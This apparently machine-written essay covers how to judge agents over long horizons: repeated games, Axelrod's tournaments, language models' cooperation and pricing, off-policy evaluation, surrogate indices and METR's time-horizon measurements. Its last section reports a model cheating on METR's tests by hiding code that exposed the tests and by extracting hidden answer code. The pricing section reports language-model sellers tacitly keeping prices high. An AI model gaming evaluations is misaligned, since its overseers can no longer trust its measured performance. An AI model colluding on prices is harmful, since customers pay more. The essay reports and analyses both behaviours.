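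The right measure for a savings manager depends on the size of the account. If he invests $10,000, his trades won't noticeably affect prices, the two measures give the same result apart from trading costs, and past prices show what another fund would have earned. If he runs a large pension fund, selling all its shares would push down the price, so he can't use the recorded prices to work out what he would have received.

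An agent can learn to keep policy regret low if its opponents have short memories. Arora and colleagues' method repeats each action for a block of rounds and judges it by its average score over the block. Against tit-for-tat, ten defections after a cooperative block earn 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 points, while ten rounds of cooperation after a block of defection earn 0 + 9 × 3 = 27. An agent that judged each round separately would see a defection earn 5 points and might conclude that it was the best move.

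No method can guarantee low policy regret against an opponent with an unlimited memory. The proof is essentially the two-doors example again, because the opponent can punish the agent for ever for its first move. Hindsight rationality falls between the two kinds of regret, since it counts how others respond after each point in the run but takes the earlier history as given. With a discount factor of 0.9, a constant defector facing tit-for-tat could gain about 17 points at almost any time by switching to cooperation, so it isn't hindsight rational. If its opponent never forgave the first defection, the defector would only lose points by switching later, so hindsight rationality would no longer rule out its behaviour.

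*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) shows that low external regret can also come with low policy regret. This happens for both players when both use methods that keep external regret low and respond only gradually to each other's recent moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, an opponent of this kind will learn to defect whatever the agent does, so the agent loses nothing by defecting. Tit-for-tat is different because its next move depends entirely on the agent's last one.

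### How repetition multiplies the stable outcomes

When both players can choose their strategies, each player's best strategy can depend on the other's. Game theorists therefore look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only her own. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both to defect, because defecting always gives a player a higher score (5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects).

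The same is true of the outcome over 100 rounds if both players know when the game will end. Neither can retaliate after the last round, so both defect in it. Nothing they do in round 99 can then affect round 100, so they defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

If there is no known last round, cooperation can be stable. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects for ever, a strategy known as grim trigger. With a discount factor of γ, continuing to cooperate is worth 3/(1 − γ). Defecting brings 5 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is at least as good when

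3 ≥ 5(1 − γ) + γ,

which means that γ must be at least 0.5. Tit-for-tat punishes less severely, so it requires more patience. A player who defects once against it and then returns to cooperation gets 5 and 0 instead of 3 and 3, and this is worthwhile unless γ is at least 2/3.

A discount factor can stand for the chance of continuing, as it did for the client's account. Burkov and Chaib-draa (2013), in *Repeated games for multiagent systems*, prefer this reading for machines because they can always break down. At γ = 0.5, the game lasts only two rounds on average, so a relationship doesn't have to be long to support cooperation. In tournaments between language models and classic strategies, *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) set the chance of stopping after each round at 10, 25 or 75 per cent, equivalent to discount factors of 0.9, 0.75 and 0.25. With the payoffs used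 here, grim trigger could sustain cooperation at the first two but not the last.

Cooperation is only one of many possible equilibria in a repeated game. The folk theorem says that any pattern of average payoffs the players could produce together can be an equilibrium, as long as everyone is patient enough and each player gets more than she could secure when the others do their worst to her. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) credits the underlying results on patience and cooperation to Friedman (1971) and Fudenberg and Maskin (1986).

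In this game, a player can always secure at least 1 point per round by defecting, so any feasible pattern that gives both players an average of more than 1 can be sustained in equilibrium if they are patient enough. For example, one player might cooperate in every round while the other defects in every second round, giving them averages of 1.5 and 4 points respectively. If each player threatens to defect for ever once the other departs from the pattern, neither can gain by departing when γ is above about 0.84. Constant defection by both players also remains an equilibrium, however patient they are.

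A client therefore can't conclude much from learning that her agent is playing an equilibrium strategy. An agent that averages 1.5 points and one that averages 4 may each be doing as well as its opponent will allow. She also needs to know which equilibria were possible and whether the agent could have steered the other player towards a better one.

Software agents may have another option, which is to read each other's source code. Hadfield and Koh discuss work by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz on programs that can do this. A program can then make its cooperation conditional on its opponent's code also cooperating, which can make cooperation an equilibrium even in a single round.

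### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself and one that chose its moves at random, and the highest average score won. According to *Evolutionary games on graphs*, each game in the first tournament lasted 200 rounds, and Axelrod ran the tournament five times. There were 14 entries, and tit-for-tat won.

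Axelrod then held a second tournament, in which the players didn't know how long each game would last. People submitted 63 programs, and tit-for-tat won again. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) recount in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* that Axelrod attributed its success to five properties: it is never the first to defect, retaliates, forgives, doesn't try to outdo its opponent, and is simple enough for others to understand.

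Tit-for-tat can never outscore its opponent in a single game, because it defects only after the opponent has done so. It wins tournaments by scoring well across many games, so its success depends on which other programs have entered. Suppose ten programs each play the other nine for 100 rounds. One is tit-for-tat, one always defects, and the other eight are identical.

| The other eight programs | Tit-for-tat's total | Constant defector's total |
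|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 891 | 904 |
| Play tit-for-tat | 2,499 | 936 |
| Always cooperate | 2,499 | 4,104 |

Tit-for-tat wins only in the middle row. If everyone else defects, it loses slightly because it cooperates in the first round of each game, and if everyone else cooperates unconditionally, it misses the chance to exploit them.

Knight and colleagues reran the second tournament 25,000 times with the original programs. Tit-for-tat won about 63 per cent of the reruns, averaging 2.88 points a round, and a program by Otto Borufsen won about 31 per cent, so Axelrod's single tournament could easily have had a different winner. Borufsen's program usually plays like tit-for-tat, but it can escape from long cycles of retaliation and stops cooperating with opponents that seem random or hostile. The program that originally came second fell to twelfth, possibly because Knight and colleagues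 corrected a bug.

They also added many newer strategies. The original field especially favoured tit-for-tat, which was hard to beat as long as the original entries formed a majority. Several little-noticed entries did well against more varied opponents, or when moves sometimes went wrong. The tournaments are good evidence that a simple cooperative strategy can succeed among reasonably cooperative opponents, but they don't show that tit-for-tat is the best strategy in general.

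### Language models in repeated games

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 language models from seven developers on 38 games. The games included the prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs, usually over ten rounds, and the models knew the number of rounds in advance. The models behaved similarly to one another in games of coordination and competition but very differently where they could cooperate.

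| Rate of cooperation | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 71.5% | 56.2% | 1.5% |
| After the opponent cooperated | 92.8% | 77.5% | 2.1% |
| After the opponent defected | 4.5% | 2.8% | 1.0% |
| In the last of ten rounds | 56.9% | 0% | Under 2.7% |

Claude Opus 4.6 behaved much like tit-for-tat. Gemini 3 Pro was similar until the last round, when it always defected. GPT-5 Nano defected almost regardless of what its opponent did. Llama 3.3 70B did the reverse of tit-for-tat, cooperating 22.2 per cent of the time after a defection and 14.3 per cent after cooperation. An opponent could exploit it by defecting.

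None of these habits is best against every opponent. Over ten rounds, an agent that always defects earns 14 points against tit-for-tat and 50 against an opponent that always cooperates. An agent that cooperates until the last round and then defects earns 32 points against either opponent.

The overall rates also depend partly on which opponents the models faced. The nine models in Affonso's frontier group, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, faced only fixed strategies and played each combination of game and opponent once. The other 16, including GPT-5 Nano, also played one another. A model that cooperates 93 per cent of the time after its opponent cooperates, but only 5 per cent of the time after its opponent defects, will look friendly or hostile depending on how often its opponents cooperate.

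This also makes the last-round figures harder to interpret. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, since it cooperated in more than half of final rounds, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for people. But he acknowledges that Claude may not have reasoned backwards from the end. Claude's cooperation rate was near 100 per cent in the first round, and some of the later fall could be retaliation against opponents that had defected rather than a response to the game ending.

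A developer's next model may also behave differently from its last. Cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, while in Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3. A client who replaces her negotiating agent with a newer version can't assume that the old agent's record still applies.

### Sellers that learn to keep prices high

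Firms play a version of the same game when they set prices. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulates four firms selling similar products that cost 1 to make. If each firm sets the best price for itself given the others' prices, they all charge 1.33 and earn about 0.08 per period. If they acted together as a monopoly, they would charge 2.05 and earn 0.20 each. But a firm that cut its price to 1.50 while the others stayed at 2.05 would earn 0.34 and leave each of the others with 0.08.

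Lee had a language model run each firm and told it to maximise long-run profit. Each model was given the last 20 periods of prices and its own short notes, and the models couldn't communicate. Lee used the cheapest model from each of four providers, with reasoning at its lowest setting, and ran every market 20 times for 200 periods. The score measures where the firms' profit fell between the competitive level (0 per cent) and the monopoly level (100 per cent).

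| All four firms use | Share of the extra monopoly profit |
|---|---|
| Claude | 79% |
| Gemini | 72% |
| DeepSeek | 24% |
| GPT | None |

Unusually, the GPT firms failed because they let their prices drift above the monopoly level instead of competing, and so lost too many customers.

The ranking changed in markets that mixed the models. DeepSeek took the largest share of the extra profit, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini opened with the highest prices, which raised profits for the whole market, but its rivals then charged a few cents less and took its customers. When a rival undercut it after the market had settled, Gemini lowered its own price only about one time in five. A retailer who chose a pricing agent by its results against copies of itself would pick Claude and reject DeepSeek, although DeepSeek did better than Claude in the mixed markets.

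These were small models in a single artificial market, so the exact ranking may not apply to real shops. Some evidence from real markets suggests that the effect of pricing software depends on rivals. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations in places with two competitors, where profit margins rose after both adopted such software but not when only one did.

Researchers disagree about why learning programs settle on high prices. In experiments that Lee describes, simple programs learned to punish a price cut and then return to the high price, which resembles the threats behind the folk theorem. Hadfield and Koh discuss another explanation, that the programs haven't explored enough to discover that a lower price would earn them more. In one study they cite, prices moved towards the competitive level when the programs were forced to explore more.

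The explanation matters to a seller judging her agent. If rivals would punish a price cut, the profit of 0.34 from undercutting them is no more real than the 500 points in the prisoner's dilemma, and she shouldn't blame the agent for passing it up. If they wouldn't respond, the agent is missing a real opportunity. Her customers, who pay the high prices, would judge them differently.

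## Estimating long-run performance from limited evidence

After choosing a standard, a client has to estimate how well her manager meets it, usually from a short record affected by luck. A longer record helps if it contains many separate, similar decisions. It helps much less if she wants to know how a different policy would have done, or if the result she cares about is still years away.

### When more decisions reveal more

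Suppose a manager makes one small trade a week. Each trade has a 60 per cent chance of succeeding if he researches it properly and a 40 per cent chance if he doesn't. His client sees only whether each trade succeeds. She can learn very little from one result, but over 1,000 trades a careful manager will succeed about 600 times and a careless one about 400, and luck will rarely move either total by more than 50.

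Radner's *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting* (1985) uses this fact to show how a client can supervise an agent whose effort she can't see. If the agent dislikes risk more than she does, they would both prefer him to earn a fixed wage and work hard. But in a single period, a fixed wage gives him no reason to work hard. Paying him by results does, but then bad luck lowers his pay.

Radner's solution is a review strategy. The client pays the fixed wage for R periods, whatever happens, and then counts the successes. The manager passes if he has at least

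q = Râ − B,

where â is the chance of success with proper effort and B is a margin for bad luck. If he passes, a new review begins. If he fails, she pays him by results for a set number of periods before starting again.

Radner makes the margin grow faster than the square root of R but more slowly than R. Luck typically moves the total by an amount proportional to the square root of R, so a careful manager rarely fails a long review. The margin also becomes a smaller share of the total as R grows, which leaves less room for slacking. The table uses a margin of half of R to the power ⅔.

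| Length of review | Successes needed | Careful manager fails | Careless manager passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 weeks | 12 | 3% | 39% |
| 125 weeks | 63 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 weeks | 550 | 0.06% | Practically never |

Radner proves that if both sides are patient enough, review strategies can form an equilibrium that brings them as close as they like to the ideal of a fixed wage and hard work. The two sides don't need a binding contract, because the manager can respond to a missed wage by working less. Radner's *Monitoring Cooperative Agreements in a Repeated Principal-Agent Relationship* (1981) has a similar result for relationships with a known end, provided they last long enough and neither side will cheat for a very small gain.

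A manager under review may still stop working before the review ends. If he has 550 successes after 900 weeks, he has already met the quota and has no reason to work for the last 100. If he has only 440, he can't reach the quota and has no reason to work either. Radner suggests giving him a share of any extra successes and making the penalty last longer the further he falls short. The proof also assumes that luck in each period is independent of luck in the others and follows the same odds. This assumption fits a manager who receives fresh money for each trade better than one whose early losses shrink the account for years.

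Later work suggests that a client gains less from long reviews than Radner's result might imply. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025), in *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives*, compare such reviews with arrangements that respond openly to each result. Pooling results gives a more accurate verdict, but the client must then attach a larger reward or penalty to that verdict, and the two effects nearly cancel. When each side has finitely many possible actions, pooling reduces the shortfall from the ideal by at most a factor proportional to √(−ln(1 − γ)), where γ is the discount factor. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.9999 increases this quantity only from 2.1 to 3.0, while the added patience alone cuts the shortfall to about a tenth. A patient client therefore loses little by telling her manager how he is doing. Pooling can help much more if the manager is paid only once, at the end.

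### How slowly luck averages out

An investment record takes a long time to become informative because markets move so much. A manager's excess return is his return minus that of a comparison fund. Dividing its yearly average by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies from year to year, gives the information ratio. The investment website Firstlinks explains how to turn this ratio into a t-statistic, which measures how far an average is from zero compared with the error to be expected from luck:

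t = (average excess return ÷ standard deviation) × √years.

A manager with no skill has only about a 2 per cent chance of reaching a t-statistic of 2, so people often use 2 as a threshold. If a manager's excess return averages 2 per cent a year with a standard deviation of 4 per cent, the ratio of the two is 0.5, and he needs (2/0.5)² = 16 years of returns to reach that threshold. The next table, from the investment adviser IFA's *Paradox of Skill*, gives the years needed in other cases.

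| Standard deviation | Average of 1% | Average of 2% | Average of 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 64 | 16 | 7 |
| 6% | 144 | 36 | 16 |

Even these figures are optimistic. If the manager's true long-run average is 2 per cent, his 16-year record is as likely to fall below that as above it, so he has only an even chance of passing the test. He would need about 32 years for an 80 per cent chance. About 23 of every 1,000 managers with no skill would also pass.

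Checking the account every month doesn't speed this up. It gives twelve times as many results, but each is noisier relative to its average, and the two effects cancel. Making many independent trades does help, because the manager's luck then averages out within each year and his ratio rises. If good years tend to follow good years, the record has to be longer. With a correlation of 0.2 between one year's excess return and the next, the manager needs roughly 24 years of results instead of 16. *Testing Sharpe ratio* (2019) provides tables that adjust for such correlation in a similar measure.

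Researchers can run a software agent many times instead of waiting, but they still need enough runs. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) warn in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* that more than a dozen may be necessary when results are lopsided or fall into two groups. In their example, a learning program called DQN has to drive a simulated car out of a valley. It takes about 425 steps on average, but hardly any trained copies are close to that average, since most need about 500 steps and some only 250.

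### Judging a policy from records of another

A client may want to know how a policy would perform before anyone tries it with her money. Off-policy evaluation estimates this from records made under a different policy. Suppose a previous manager ran many accounts and, for each one, tossed a coin every year to choose between shares and bonds. To evaluate "always buy shares", the client could look for accounts where the coin picked shares every time. Over two years, one account in four would match on average. Over 20 years, only one in 2²⁰, or about a million, would.

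Importance weighting extends this idea to policies that match the records only partly. It gives each record the weight

w = [π(a₁ | h₁)/π₀(a₁ | h₁)] × … × [π(aₕ | hₕ)/π₀(aₕ | hₕ)],

where H is the number of steps, π(aₜ | hₜ) is the chance that the new policy takes the recorded action after the recorded history, and π₀(aₜ | hₜ) is the same chance under the old policy. The estimate is the average of each record's total reward multiplied by its weight. In the two-year example, matching records get a weight of 2 × 2 = 4 and the rest get 0.

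This estimate is correct on average, as long as the old policy had some chance of taking each action the new one would take. But with 1,000 records of 20 steps, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that none matches the new policy's choices at every step, and the estimate is then zero. If one does match, the estimate is about 1,049 times that account's result.

The next table shows how the variance of the weights grows when the old policy tossed a fair coin at each step.

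| New policy's chance of buying shares | 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.5 | 1.2 | 50 |
| 75% | 8 | 86 | 4.9 billion |
| 100% | 1,023 | about 1 million | about 10³⁰ |

1,000 records are about as informative as 12 made under the new policy when the variance is 86. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) calls this exponential growth in variance the "curse of horizon". In Radner's reviews, a longer record contains more trials of the same behaviour, but here each record is a single trial of a whole policy, however long it is.

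One simple improvement is to weight each reward only by the choices made up to that point, since later choices can't have affected it. Another is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records, which introduces some bias but usually reduces the variance.

### Two remedies and their assumptions

A client could instead build a model of the market from the records and use it to predict how the new policy would do. The prediction would vary less from sample to sample, but if the model were wrong, more records might not correct it. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, combine the two methods. Their estimate starts with the model's prediction and uses importance weights only to correct its errors. Working backwards from the last step, it is

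estimateₜ = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ × (rₜ + γ × estimateₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ)).

Here sₜ is the state, rₜ is the reward, and ρₜ is the weight for step t alone. V̂ is the model's prediction for the new policy from that state, and Q̂ is its prediction after the recorded action.

Suppose the client wants to evaluate one year in bonds, which always earn $300, and the model wrongly predicts $290. Half the records are of bonds, so ordinary importance weighting counts each bond record as 2 × $300 = $600 and every other record as $0. The combined method counts each bond record as $290 + 2 × ($300 − $290) = $310 and every other record as $290. Both methods average $300, but the combined method's values vary far less.

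This method helps much less with shares, which gain $2,000 or lose $1,500. If the model predicts an average gain of $500 when the true average is $600, the standard deviation of a single record's estimate falls only from about $2,500 to $2,430. Nearly all the variation comes from the market, and predicting the average can't remove it.

The method is called "doubly robust" because, with enough data, it gives the right answer if either the model or the old policy's probabilities are right. Jiang and Li focus on the case where those probabilities are known. The client must then fit the model on separate records to avoid bias. Jiang and Li also prove that when every history counts as a different state, no unbiased method can have a lower variance than theirs has with a perfect model. This minimum variance depends on the squared weights, so it can still grow exponentially with the horizon.

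Liu and colleagues weight each step separately instead of multiplying weights over the whole run. They multiply two ratios: how much more often the new policy would visit the current state than the old one, and how much more likely it would be to take the recorded action. Suppose a robot moves around a ring of rooms and earns 1 for each clockwise move. The old policy moves clockwise 75 per cent of the time and the new one 25 per cent. Over a long run both visit every room equally often, so only the second ratio matters. It is 0.25/0.75 = ⅓ for a clockwise move, and the estimated average reward is 0.75 × ⅓ = 0.25, which matches the new policy's true average. The variance of this weight stays the same however long the run is, while the variance of a whole-run weight would reach about 23 million after 20 steps.

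In tests on a simulated taxi with 2,000 possible states, this method was almost as accurate as running the new policy itself. It improved as the records grew longer, while the standard methods got worse.

The method assumes that the state contains everything relevant to what happens next, and that the old policy visits every state the new one would. It also requires an estimate of how often the new policy would visit each state, which was easy in the ring only because of its symmetry. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) shows that using these frequencies doesn't always reduce the variance, even when they are known exactly. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) combines state weights with predicted values, so the estimate can be accurate if either the weights or the values are.

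These assumptions are more plausible for a warehouse robot that keeps returning to the same shelves than for savings that may grow for decades and never return to the same balance. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that in the worst case, any method's error must grow exponentially with the horizon.

### Treating sepsis

The problem is serious in medicine, where researchers can't test an unproven policy on patients. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, studied the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Every four hours, a policy chose among 25 combinations of five levels of intravenous fluid and five levels of a drug that raises blood pressure. The only reward came at the end and depended on whether the patient survived.

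Gottesman and colleagues trained a policy on 80 per cent of the patients, evaluated it on the other 3,855, and repeated this with 50 random splits.

| | Patients whose whole treatment matched | Their average stay |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 25 | 3.7 four-hour periods |
| Clinicians' commonest action in each state | 167 | 6 periods |
| All patients in the data | n/a | 13 periods |

Fewer than 1 per cent of the test patients provided usable evidence about the learned policy, and those patients were unusual and had short stays. Even a fixed rule designed to follow the clinicians as closely as possible matched only about 4 per cent of the test patients.

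The estimates were correspondingly poor. On a scale from −100 for death to 100 for survival, importance weighting without dividing by the total weight gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range. A model-based estimate gave the learned policy about 70, although discounting meant that even a policy that saved every patient would score only about 50 if their stays remained the same length. The clinicians scored about 30, and 21 per cent of their patients died. A weighted doubly robust estimate suggested that the learned policy was better than the clinicians, but a weighted method that didn't use the model showed no such advantage.

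That method also ranked a policy of never giving either treatment above all the others, because the only records that matched it came from patients who had received neither and were less ill to begin with. Earlier studies used a simpler check, testing whether patients survived more often when their doses were closer to the learned policy's advice. They did, but the same pattern appeared for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone, because sicker patients get larger doses and are more likely to die.

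Gottesman and colleagues recommend proposing only policies close to what doctors already do, and counting the matching records before trusting an estimate. They also want clinicians to check that the records contain whatever influenced each treatment decision, because no statistical test can establish this. Old records are still valuable, but mainly for finding small improvements to current practice.

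### Predicting distant results from early signs

Sometimes a client can test a new policy but can't wait for its final result, so she needs a proxy, something she can measure now that stands in for the later result. For example, doctors measure the amount of HIV in a patient's blood long before they know how long the patient will live. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) notes that websites measure how much people use a service long before they know who will stay.

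The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed combining several proxies into a surrogate index. In simplified notation, the index is

μ(S, X) = E[Y | S, X],

the average final result Y among people with proxies S and background X. Researchers estimate it from older records that contain both the proxies and the final result. They then run a short experiment and compare the average index with and without the new policy.

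Suppose older records show that savers who are still paying into their accounts after six months have $30,000 on average after ten years, and the others have $10,000. A new app raises the share still paying after six months from 50 to 60 per cent. The index predicts an average gain of 0.1 × $20,000 = $2,000 per saver, which nobody can check for another nine and a half years.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions behind this method. The first is that no unrecorded factor affects both who gets the new policy and how they do, which random assignment ensures. The second is that proxies and final results are related in the same way in the older records and the experiment. The third and most demanding is surrogacy, which means that once we know someone's proxies and background, also knowing whether they had the new policy would not help us predict their final result.

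Surrogacy can fail even when the proxy and the result are strongly correlated. Suppose the app's extra savers keep paying in only because it makes withdrawals awkward. They stop in the seventh month and still end up with $10,000, and every user pays $300 in fees over the ten years.

| | Without the app | With the app |
|---|---|---|
| Still paying after six months | 50% | 60% |
| Final savings of those still paying | $30,000 | $26,367 |
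| Final savings of the others | $10,000 | $9,700 |
| Average final savings | $20,000 | $19,700 |
| Average predicted by the index | $20,000 | $22,000 |

In both groups, people who are still paying after six months end up far richer than those who aren't. But the app lowers average savings by $300 when the index predicts a gain of $2,000. The proxy mostly identified people who were already disciplined, and the app raised the proxy without making anyone more disciplined. (An agent rewarded for raising a proxy has a reason to look for such shortcuts.)

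One way to reduce this risk is to learn the surrogate index from past experiments, which show what happened to the final result when something changed the proxy. Another is to wait for some final results and compare them with the index's estimates. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) did this with revenue over 18 months as the final result. After the first month, effects estimated with the index were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue. But choosing whom to target by maximising revenue over the first one to six months did no detectably better than existing practice.

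This is encouraging evidence for combining proxies, but 18 months is much shorter than a savings plan, and a successful check on one policy doesn't guarantee surrogacy for the next. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) reports that some people in industry use "surrogate index" loosely, for any formula that estimates long-term effects from short-term ones. The simplest, an "autosurrogate", takes the short-term effect on a measure, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor, as the long-term effect on the same measure. For the savings app, this would mean assuming that ten extra savers in every hundred were still paying in years later.

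### Whether long tasks need more data in principle

So far, the problem has been judging a policy from too few suitable records. When an agent can choose its own actions and restart any number of times, the question is instead whether it needs more runs to learn a good policy when each run is longer. Sample complexity is the amount of experience the agent needs to learn such a policy.

Jiang and Agarwal's *Open Problem* (2018) pointed out that the best theoretical results hardly depended on the horizon, even though people regarded long horizons as very challenging. Jiang and Agarwal suspected that technical assumptions were hiding the difficulty, and conjectured that without those assumptions the number of runs needed must grow at least as fast as some power of the horizon.

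*Is Long Horizon RL More Difficult Than Short Horizon RL?* (2020) disproved the conjecture that the number of runs needed to learn a task must grow polynomially with its horizon, the number of steps in each run. The proof covers tasks whose states and actions can be listed in a table. It gives a method for which the number of runs grows only with the logarithm of the horizon, or a power of that logarithm. Increasing the horizon from 10 steps to 1,000 triples the logarithm. The method needs less data but more computation, as one of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers observed.

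The result is stated in terms of runs, so the same number of runs involves a hundred times as many steps when each run lasts 1,000 steps instead of 10. Rewards are also scaled so that each run's total lies between 0 and 1. If each step can earn up to $1, an error of 0.01 on this scale means 10 cents over 10 steps but $10 over 1,000. Estimating the 1,000-step total to within 10 cents would require an error of no more than 0.0001. Since the data needed to estimate an average usually grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, this could take 10,000 times as many runs.

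What the agent can observe may matter more than the number of steps. For example, a lock with two buttons might open only after the right sequence of 20 presses. If a light shows after each press whether the sequence is right so far, the agent learns at least one more correct press from every failed run and opens the lock within 21 runs. Without the light, it may have to try all 1,048,576 sequences.

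When there are too many states to list, agents usually rely on a summary of each state's important features. *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2019) shows that even when this summary is good in a precise mathematical sense, several common types of learning method need an amount of data that grows exponentially with the horizon on some tasks.

The favourable results are most useful for agents that can practise in a simulator. A client with a ten-year savings plan would have to wait 210 years for 21 runs. If the agent practises on simulated markets instead, any errors in the simulation will affect what it learns.

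## Testing AI agents on long tasks

Most of the work people now give software agents would take a person only hours or days, not the ten years of a savings plan, so testers can repeat a task many times and count the successes. Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer, but it's harder to say how long a task is, what counts as success, or why agents fail at longer ones.

### How METR measures the 50% time horizon

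METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs, not how long the agent takes. When an agent with a two-hour horizon completes a two-hour task, it usually does so several times faster than a person would.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (If one person needs one hour and another four, the geometric mean is two.) Where it has no reliable human times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*,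 the curve is a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time, which amounts to

P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the agent succeeds on 80 per cent of half-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is then half an hour.

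METR counts only coherent tasks that nobody could easily split up. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task. Debugging a complex system might count as a long task, because each fix exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor, and a person who already knew it would often be much quicker.

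### The values so far

In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The table combines estimates from that month with two that METR published later.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
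| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Added May 2026 | At least 16 hours |

On METR's original set of tasks, GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Both figures are somewhat too high because of a statistical mistake. METR corrected it in March, which lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth. The measured horizons also depend on which tasks are used.

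When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The enlarged set has 228 tasks, but only 31 take a person eight hours or more. When a model succeeds on most of those, the set provides very little evidence of the task length at which its success rate would fall to half.

METR has since turned to other kinds of test. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five selected tasks, including a low-budget version of a race to train a small language model quickly and the assessment of a set of conceptual arguments. METR published a wider update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot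 Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

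### How far to trust the numbers

The trend in time horizons is more robust than any single estimate. The blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but the horizons themselves changed much more. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed raised them by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would multiply or divide them by 2.3. With an error of that size, an estimate of 12 hours could mean anything from about 5 to 28 hours.

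The trend could also be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, because their times would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

Multiplying the time a task takes people by the same factor does not always make it harder for agents by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the results of 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, then climbed steadily. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

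### What to do with a run that cheats

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it would later have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

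METR then calculated the horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. Excluding the runs that involved cheating instead removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval in the middle row extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement.

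The first row is closest to what a client wants to know, since a report copied from an answer key is no use to someone who has no answer key. But it may understate what the model can do, because a run that took a shortcut might have succeeded honestly if the shortcut had been closed. Counting the cheating as success has the opposite fault. It measures how well the model finds holes in METR's tests, and there is no reason for that to match its skill at the work. The rate of cheating can also depend on the wording of the instructions, so the same model might get a different horizon after a small change to the prompt. (Why training can encourage such shortcuts is a matter for the next section.)

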